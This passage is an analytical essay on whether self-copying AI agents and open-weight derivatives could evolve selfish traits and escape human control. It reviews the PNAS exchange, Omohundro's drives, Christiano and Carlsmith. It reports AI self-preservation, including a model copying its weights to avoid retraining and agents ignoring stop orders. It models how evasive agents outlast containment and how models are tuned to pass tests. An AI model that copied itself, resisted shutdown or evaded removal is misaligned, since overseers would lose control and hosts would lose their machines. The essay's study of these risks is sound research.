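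An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that, for the process to be Darwinian, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without designers noticing and selecting against it.

However, no initial motive is necessary. If some variants happen to cut corners in ways that testers miss, people will copy them for their good results. But such a variant with a 4.5% advantage would take more than 100 generations to grow from 1% of the population to a majority, and the longest lineages on Hugging Face have fewer than 40.

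Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AIs copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Such AIs would be like domestic animals that have gone feral. After many generations, they might seek dominance and aggressively resist anyone trying to switch them off, which could gravely endanger human societies.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals gives false reassurance. In a *PNAS* paper quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they argue that farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk or the colour of fur, which don't make an animal harder to control. They think people will probably select AI for cognitive capacity, and so close "the very gap that enables human control".

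Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer. After decades of improvement, chess programs reliably beat even the best grandmasters, yet they are as easy to control as ever. In his view, a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence. Someone has to program that desire, or it has to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess is a convenient example for him, though, because being good at it doesn't help a program escape, whereas being good at writing code and managing servers does. In Palisade's tests, newer Claude models produced working copies far more often than older ones, more likely because their general skills had improved than because anyone had tried to make them copy themselves. Biologists call this a correlated response: selecting for one trait also changes another. The result supports Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's claim that greater ability can erode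 control, at least where control depends on the AI being unable to do something. But it doesn't show that more capable models are more inclined to escape, which is the part Boudry disputes.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry condensed this essay into a letter, "Domesticated, not feral", which *PNAS* published in July 2026 with a reply from the three researchers. According to the reply, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called their assessment of how close it is "overstated".

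Müller and colleagues answer that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and may never see a rare catastrophic failure. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. If people have a million conversations a day with the model, it will fail about ten times a day.

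In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that AI breeders may see only a model's behaviour, but points out that dog breeders worked that way for millennia. This is true, but a dog with a hidden flaw threatens the people around it, whereas a model's hidden flaw is in every copy, so the size of a possible accident grows with the number of copies, even if selection isn't blind.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues warn that an AI able to deceive people and act on its own would have leverage over them, which it might use to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry thinks language models produce only the appearance of deception, because they continue text in the way their training data suggests. A moth's markings are deceptive in the biological sense because genes for fooling predators leave more copies. He sees no such feedback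 for a language model, whose future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

That may be right for a single conversation with a company's chatbot, but it is less convincing for open-weight derivatives and self-copying agents. A derivative that seems better than it is could gain users and descendants, which is why Hendrycks lists appearing useful among the traits that might spread. The feedback is direct for an agent hiding from a machine's owner, because it survives only if the owner fails to notice it.

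Müller and colleagues cite tests by Pan and by Palisade to show that the danger is near. But Palisade's agents had easy targets and were instructed to copy themselves. The tests show that agents have much of the ability they would need to leave human control, but they don't show that agents are evolving.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want policy to prepare for the collapse of society because some experts think AI could cause it. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, and blames the ban on Golden Rice, a crop engineered to provide vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. He accepts that a risk of irreversible catastrophe may call for special caution, but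 doubts that technical knowledge of AI is enough to judge whether it will develop drives of its own.

The two sides differ less on policy than this suggests, because Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks an accidental or malicious release is bound to happen at some point. The two sides still disagree about whether choices by many separate people count as breeding, whether greater intelligence weakens control, and how much damage feral AI would do.

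Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think evolvable AI could bring about a major transition in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly 4 billion years. Szathmáry has warned that evolvable AI might replace or at least dominate humans. Boudry expects a long contest between attackers and defenders that neither side permanently wins.

### Many choosers and no single breeder

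Open-weight derivatives are the clearest case in which the two sides describe the same facts differently. Boudry quotes a passage from the *PNAS* paper in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that open-weight models look "less like husbandry and more like ecology" because they are easy to copy and many people choose among them. He replies that thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan. He thinks people's varied aims make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish, just as breeders' varied aims led to many kinds of dog.

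The answer depends on whether the people choosing models share any preference. If half of all developers prefer to build on formal models and half on chatty ones, their choices cancel out and the average doesn't change. But if they all slightly prefer models that act without asking for confirmation, so that such models have 5% more derivatives, selection favours that trait however much the developers disagree about everything else. The change would be slow, with the trait rising from 10% of the population to about 15% in ten generations.

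Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases where people changed a breed by keeping the animals they liked, without meaning to change it. Boudry and Friederich mention the idea only as a step in Darwin's argument, but it may describe Hugging Face better than either deliberate breeding or ecology does. People make every derivative, so the population is domesticated by the usual criterion. But nobody plans how the population will change, and much of the reassurance in Boudry and Friederich's argument comes from the foresight of the people doing the selecting.

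Some of the people who select models also want harmful traits. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that even if companies select for docility, platforms may later select for engagement and attackers for offensive ability. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. The harm comes from people pursuing their own goals, so he sees no reason to call the product selfish. Whether the harm comes from people or from a selfish AI matters less to the victims, but it affects the remedy, since laws can deter a person who breeds a harmful model.

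Most of these choosers want a model that obeys them. A derivative that no longer refuses dangerous requests is more obedient to its user and less obedient to the developer who trained it to refuse. Selection for obedience could therefore make models more dangerous to third parties without making them selfish in any ordinary sense. Nobody has yet shown that such derivatives leave more offspring than similar models.

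Hendrycks's argument also fits this setting poorly, because models here usually spread when someone likes them. Selfish behaviour that noticeably hurts users should make a model less popular. The argument is stronger when users can't see the harm or when it falls on other people. Even then, selection has had few generations in which to act.

Although there are a huge number of choosers, a few large developers also have disproportionate influence, because most fine-tunes come from a small number of base models. Most derivatives start with whatever those developers trained into the base models, which resembles breeding. But the developers lose control on release, because they can't recall a file that others have downloaded.

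### Agents without a willing host

An agent that lives on seized machines uses someone else's property to spread, so it meets Hendrycks's definition of selfishness from its first copy, without having to evolve the trait. It can also be entirely obedient, like the agents in Palisade's chain, which all did what their prompts told them to do. If such a chain escaped its creator's control, the copies might keep obeying an instruction that nobody could withdraw.

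No host chooses these agents, so Boudry and Friederich's concession applies. But the change they fear, a gradual build-up of selfish drives, also requires heritable variation, and agents that copy their files exactly don't produce it. A reader who commented on Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were pets. Exact copying would preserve tame traits even better, so copies of a model trained to refuse harmful requests would keep that training. This helps little if the person who launches the agent picks a model whose refusals have been removed.

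Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent agents might escape blind selection by planning their own evolution. An agent that tests changes before copying itself already does this on a small scale. But each agent can plan only its own copies. If agents follow different plans, those whose plans produce more surviving copies will still become more common. Selection would end only if one agent controlled the reproduction of all the others, or if the agents agreed on limits and enforced them.

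Boudry also finds it reassuring that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison is reasonable as long as agents need machines that people power and maintain, because an agent that destroyed those people would soon stop running. It offers much less reassurance about lesser harms, such as stolen data or clogged networks. It would also fail if agents could maintain their own hardware, which is when Hendrycks expects reciprocity to end. Boudry notes that humans drove several large species to extinction, though he attributes this to an unusual mismatch in intelligence.

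### Does removal restore control?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any containment less than 100% effective will select for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that this could make feral AI very hard to eradicate. Whether it does depends on which kinds of agents exist and how many copies of each survive.

Suppose each agent makes four copies and then stops working. Defenders find and delete 90% of the copies of an ordinary type before they can reproduce, but only 60% of the copies of a type that hides better. An ordinary agent then leaves 0.4 surviving copies on average and an evasive one leaves 1.6. Starting with 1,000 agents, of which 1% are evasive, the population changes like this:

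| Generation | Ordinary agents | Evasive agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 396 | 16 | 412 |
| 2 | 158 | 26 | 184 |
| 3 | 63 | 41 | 104 |
| 4 | 25 | 66 | 91 |
| 5 | 10 | 105 | 115 |

For four generations, the defenders seem to be winning. By the fifth, nine in ten agents are evasive and the population is growing again.

Imperfect containment can prevent this. If defenders deleted 80% of the evasive copies, each evasive agent would leave 0.8 surviving copies on average. The evasive type would still become a larger share of the population, but the whole population would die out. With four copies per agent, removal works as long as it catches more than 75% of every type. If no evasive type existed and agents copied themselves exactly, the original 90% deletion rate would be enough.

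How defenders clean machines also affects which agents survive. Deleting whatever a scanner recognizes favours agents that the scanner misses. Wiping every machine on a schedule removes hidden agents along with the rest, so it favours fast copying but not hiding. Fixing the weakness that let agents in stops every type that relied on it and favours any that can get in another way.

Boudry argues that defenders can keep up, because computer viruses and worms have spread since the 1980s without bringing down civilization. That record is encouraging, but people wrote nearly all the new versions of those programs. Agents that can revise and test their own code might produce useful variants faster, and the history of malware doesn't show how defenders would cope.

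When moderators remove derivatives from Hugging Face, any evasion comes from the uploaders, not the models. If moderators search for words such as "uncensored", uploaders can leave them out, and the surviving models will behave the same under different labels. If moderators test behaviour instead, uploaders may modify models to pass the known tests.

Removing a model cuts it off from new users on the site and probably leaves it with fewer derivatives there. But people can upload surviving copies elsewhere or make the same modification to the original base model again, so removing one popular derivative does little to reduce a trait that modifiers keep adding.

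### Proposals for central control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to prevent the problem earlier. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, summarizes their main recommendation as "absolute and complete" centralized human control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh report that the three researchers would also treat adapters, fine-tunes and merges as genetic material, so that control covers the parts people use to build new variants.

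Absolute control is hard to reconcile with open-weight models. Once people have downloaded the weights, no authority can approve every copy or even know about all of them. A central authority could control future releases and hosting sites, but full control would end open weights as they work today.

Rana and Singh make a more limited proposal. They would first check whether a system has the parts of an evolutionary loop: a way to start new instances, traits that persist, ways to vary, pressures that favour some variants, and access to outside tools or machines. Developers of high-impact agents would record each variant's ancestry and sign every variant so they could revoke it later. Developers would also run the agents in restricted environments, test that shutdown works, and bar the agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves unsupervised.

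These measures would work best where the host cooperates. A cloud company could refuse to run an agent with no valid signature, but a hijacked television box would run it anyway. The measures could still restrict the most capable agents, because large models need hardware that exists mostly in data centres. Ancestry records would need independent checks, since uploaders on Hugging Face already misreport or omit the parents of their models.

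The results of central control also depend on what the controller wants and how well it can test AI systems. If a single authority approved every system using one flawed test, they could all share the same undetected fault. Separate breeders with different tests would be less likely to make the same mistake, but one of them might deliberately release an agent that the others would have stopped.

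## Would selection change an agent's values or only its behaviour?

Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish traits is about what AI systems do, whatever they are trying to achieve. But two agents can do the same thing for different reasons. One might copy itself because it wants as many copies of itself as possible to exist, which makes copying a final aim, something it wants for its own sake. Another might copy itself only as a means of proving mathematical theorems, because more copies can prove more of them.

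Selection acts on final aims only if they affect how many copies an agent leaves. Suppose 50 agents want to win chess games, 50 want to prove theorems, and every agent leaves three copies. The covariance between aim and fitness in the Price equation is zero, so half the agents still have each aim after selection. If each chess player left only two copies because it spent more time on chess, the chess players' share would fall to 40%.

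An aim can also spread by hitchhiking with a useful trait. If the first agent with a good method for installing models happened to have the aim of winning at chess, its many descendants would inherit that aim along with the method.

### Different aims, the same means

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicts that the robot would resist being switched off, because it wins no games while off, and that it would also steal resources and break into other machines to copy itself. The general reason, according to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), is that most goals require physical and computational resources,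 and more resources usually lead to better results.

If this is right, selection could barely distinguish the chess player from the theorem prover, because both would seize machines and copy themselves.

The argument assumes an agent that works out the long-term consequences of its actions. Omohundro thinks AI systems will become like this because less rational agents waste resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. But he notes that evolution only removes weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, whereas an agent that examined itself could fix the others too. Selection alone might therefore leave agents much less rational than the ideal he describes.

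Current agents tend to copy themselves only in some situations. For example, the threat of retraining led Claude 3 Opus to take its own weights in many of Greenblatt and colleagues' trials. This fits Omohundro's prediction that an agent will protect its aims, since a copy of the old weights would not be retrained.

### The cost of wanting something else

An agent that acts on an aim other than growth has to use some of its resources on it. Suppose an agent's machines earn a 10% return each period, which it can use to buy more machines. An agent that reinvests everything grows by 10% per period, while one that spends a tenth of its return on chess grows by 9%. If each starts with one machine, after 100 periods the first has about 13,781 machines and the second has about 5,529, so the first has 2.5 times as many. After 500 periods, it has 96 times as many.

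Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has replied that an agent with other aims can postpone the spending, grow as fast as a rival that cares only about growth, and then use what it has gained. In the example, the chess player spends the equivalent of about 614 machines over the 100 periods. If it waited and spent the same amount at the end, it would still have 13,166 machines, more than twice as many as it has when it spends along the way.

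When the patient agent finally spends, it does lose ground to a rival that never spends. If it used up half its machines, its share of the two agents' total would fall from a half to a third. But it would keep that third if it went back to reinvesting, whereas the agent that spends a tenth of every return loses ground every period.

Selection would therefore act on patience. With a 10% return, giving up one machine's worth of chess now allows 1.1 machines' worth in the next period. If each unit of chess is equally valuable, an agent will wait as long as it values next period's chess at more than about 91% of today's. The same threshold applies to an agent that values theorems. Christiano concludes that selection favours those who care about the distant future, regardless of what they want from it.

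An agent on a hijacked machine may have only a few days before someone deletes it. If it wants to play chess itself, it has little reason to wait, but if it wants chess games won and doesn't mind who wins them, it can rely on its surviving copies to win them later. Selection for patience would therefore also select against agents that care mainly about what happens to themselves.

### Aims that can't wait

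The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Christiano's reply in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025). He calls it the strategy-stealing assumption, meaning that agents with good values can use any strategy their competitors use. He thinks it may well be false in important ways.

An agent can postpone pursuing aims about what eventually happens, but not aims about how to act in the meantime. An agent that refuses to lie or break into computers can't imitate a rival's break-ins and make up for them later. One that wants to protect people has a vulnerability that an indifferent rival lacks. On hijacked machines, selection could therefore favour agents that don't care about the owners, regardless of whether those agents want to play chess or prove theorems. It would remove the restraints that developers most want to keep. Where hosts choose which agents to run, the same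 restraints could be an advantage.

Carlsmith worries most about agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, which he calls a locust-like value system. He imagines them colonizing space and burning each galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted to turn galaxies into paper clips could match that speed only by burning the material it needed to make them. If the 1% were a growth advantage that compounded over 100 steps, the total advantage would be 2.7-fold.

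The locusts like consuming resources, so they have nothing to gain from an agreement to stop. In an arms race, by contrast, both sides would prefer to build fewer weapons and could agree to do so. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require preventing agents like the locusts from arising or becoming powerful. The amount of control this would take frightens him because it could lead to totalitarianism or stagnation.

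The space example depends on there always being another galaxy. A self-copying agent on Earth has a limited supply of machines, and using one up quickly would often get the agent deleted. Whether locust-like agents would win on Earth depends on how fast new machines become available, as well as on the agents' values.

### Can competition remove what makes life worth living?

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers the same problem for whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do almost any mental work. Shulman cites a 2004 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned that unrestrained competition among such minds could largely eliminate happiness, conscious experience and humour.

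Copying emulations would be cheap, so their owners or the emulations themselves could keep making more until wages barely covered the rent on the hardware. Suppose the rent is $10 a day and competition has pushed pay down to $1 an hour for a ten-hour day. An emulation that spends one of those hours telling jokes earns $9 and can't pay its rent. A patient emulation would put off the jokes, work all ten hours and survive, but it would have nothing left to save. It could keep its love of jokes indefinitely, but postponing an aim only helps fulfil it if someone eventually has a surplus to spend on it.

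Shulman argues that this competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. For example, a group could save the state of a rested, focused worker, start a fresh copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. If people's average output is half their best, this would double the work done on the same hardware. Emulations that cared about their own survival would want to escape deletion, and they could lose their livelihoods to groups whose members accepted it.

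An emulation's willingness to be deleted could come from many values. It might think that a nearly identical copy is the same person, so deletion is no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Another emulation might accept death for the group as a soldier does for a country. A third emulation might think its replacement will do more good. Selection would favour all three equally over an emulation that tried to escape.

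*Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010) extended the argument to intelligent programs in general. Language models already resemble Shulman's workers in one respect, because each new conversation can start from the same saved weights. Selecting them for a willingness to be deleted would be necessary only if they began to resist deletion.

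The economist Robin Hanson doubts that superorganisms would become very large. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he replies that copies assigned to different tasks would adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they had learned. A single version that was good at the average task could be much worse at each task than a specialist. Keeping everyone's values the same might also be expensive, while property rights and contracts provide many of the benefits of coordination without shared values. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself.

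Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to share values. His objection about specialists is weaker if agents can specialize through their prompts and notes while keeping identical weights, and stronger if good performance requires fine-tuning a separate model for each task.

Beren Millidge disputes worries like Bostrom's more directly in a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. He points out that fierce competition produced human values. Groups that cooperate can defeat isolated individuals, so evolution favoured affection, friendship and anger at cheats. No single species of plankton has replaced the rest, even though plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, because when one species becomes common, others benefit from specializing against it.

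Millidge thinks AI systems might develop similar values if many of them had roughly equal power, gained from trading, and remembered who had cheated. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't calculate the consequences of every theft. An AI that could calculate them might cooperate whenever doing so benefited it, without valuing cooperation for its own sake. Hendrycks argues that cooperation between AIs might also exclude people.

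### What exact copying preserves

Exact copying preserves every value stored in an agent's weights and prompt, including those that don't help it reproduce. Inexact copying lets such values drift, as unselected content did in Hintze's lineages. If each copy has a 1% chance of altering an aim that doesn't affect fitness, about 37% of lineages will still have the original aim after 100 generations.

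An agent that cares about its goal, however, has a reason to keep that goal from changing. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and acquires, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion, the goal of burning them. The original agent would not want its future self to burn books, so it would guard its goals carefully. By the same logic, it would check that its copies shared those goals. Hintze's tiny models did not care about the stories they carried, so they are a poor guide to how such an agent would behave.

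Checking copies takes resources, so an agent's values can again put it at a disadvantage. In the reinvestment example, an agent that spent a tenth of its return on checking its copies would fall behind by a factor of 2.5 in 100 periods, just like an agent that spent it on chess. Carlsmith points out that agents that don't care what their successors value wouldn't need to spend anything on checking.

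An agent that copies its weights exactly can preserve its aims with very little effort. Comparing two weight files is quick and requires no understanding of what the weights do. Finding out whether a fine-tuned copy still has its parent's aims is much harder, because tests may miss situations in which the two would act differently. Agents that must keep retraining to stay competitive may therefore have to risk losing their aims. Shulman expects that if changes to brain emulations raised their productivity but sometimes altered their values, competition could force everyone to adopt the changes.

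Agents with identical weights may develop different aims if they keep notes. One copy might record that hosts tolerate it when it is helpful, while another might record that hosts never notice it. The emulations Shulman describes deal with this by agreeing to be deleted after a limited time and replaced with fresh copies of the saved state, before experience changes their values. An agent could similarly delete its notes at regular intervals, but it would lose whatever it had learned about copying itself.

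Omohundro describes an unusual case in which an agent might deliberately delete the parts of its goals it never expected to use, because storing them took up significant space. A goal stated in a sentence of a large language model's prompt takes up almost no space, so this pressure would be weak.

### Derivatives chosen for their conduct

People choosing among derivatives on Hugging Face can respond only to what they see a model do or what others report about it. If two models behave identically in every situation that users encounter, a difference in their aims won't affect how many derivatives each has.

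The differences may also be too rare to matter. Suppose one model tries to be accurate and another tries to please the user, but their answers noticeably differ in only one conversation in 1,000. A developer who tries 200 conversations before choosing a parent model has an 18% chance of seeing any difference. The 82% of developers who saw none would choose on other grounds, such as size or licence. Those who did see a difference might not understand what caused it, and some might prefer the model that pleased them.

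Fine-tuning could widen or narrow the gap between a model's values and its behaviour without any selection. Training a model to give short answers might leave its aims intact, or might accidentally make it more eager to please. Such a change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. If nobody tests for these changes, they could build up along a lineage while the models' visible behaviour stayed the same.

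Human preferences would select more strongly on models' aims if people gave models more varied and independent work. A model that manages a business for a month encounters far more situations than one that answers 200 questions, so its aims have more chances to affect the result. But many of those effects may go unnoticed too, especially if they harm someone other than the owner.

### Does wanting copies beat using them?

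Self-copying agents that want to be copied could have an advantage while agents are still poor planners. Christiano thinks evolution gave animals direct drives because animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal. An animal that had to work out why eating would help its great-grandchildren might starve. Similarly, an agent that wants to prove theorems has to remember that making copies of itself will help.

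This could decide whether the theorem prover's lineage survives. In the earlier example, an agent needed 20 attempts at copying to leave 1.2 copies on average. If the theorem prover makes only 16 because it spends too long on a proof, it leaves 0.96 on average, and its lineage eventually dies out. An agent prompted only to copy itself wouldn't lose attempts this way.

The two kinds of agent also behave differently when copying stops being useful. Suppose obedient agents copy themselves only because their creator asked them to, and each leaves 1.2 copies on average. If the creator later sends a stop order that reaches 10% of each generation before they reproduce, that average falls to 1.08. Agents that want copies for their own sake ignore the order and still leave 1.2. Starting from equal numbers, they would outnumber the obedient agents about eight to one after 20 generations.

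A crude urge to copy can also be a handicap, because it may lead an agent to make copies when hiding would be safer, or to crowd a machine until the owner notices. In Shulman's economic example, an improved emulation that reproduced as much as it could would drive its own wages down to subsistence. A group that limited its numbers would keep more of the profit and could spend it on further improvements. An agent that wanted many copies in the long run would recognise this too, so if it planned well it would behave more like the theorem prover.

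Agents might even deliberately turn means into final goals. Omohundro credits Shulman with the example of an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge. If rivals know it will retaliate even when doing so hurts it, they have more reason to leave it alone. Carlsmith also suggests that valuing power or growth for its own sake may be a competitive advantage, which would create a steady pressure towards locust-like values.

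But in a population of exact copies of the theorem prover, every agent will still want to prove theorems, no matter how useful a stronger desire to be copied might be.

Researchers could test how much the difference matters by running two groups of agents with the same weights on a simulated network. They would prompt one group to make as many copies of themselves as possible, and the other to solve as many problems as possible, with permission to copy themselves. If both groups spread equally fast, Omohundro's argument would have some support. The researchers could then send a stop order, or make additional copies useless for solving problems, and see which agents kept copying themselves.
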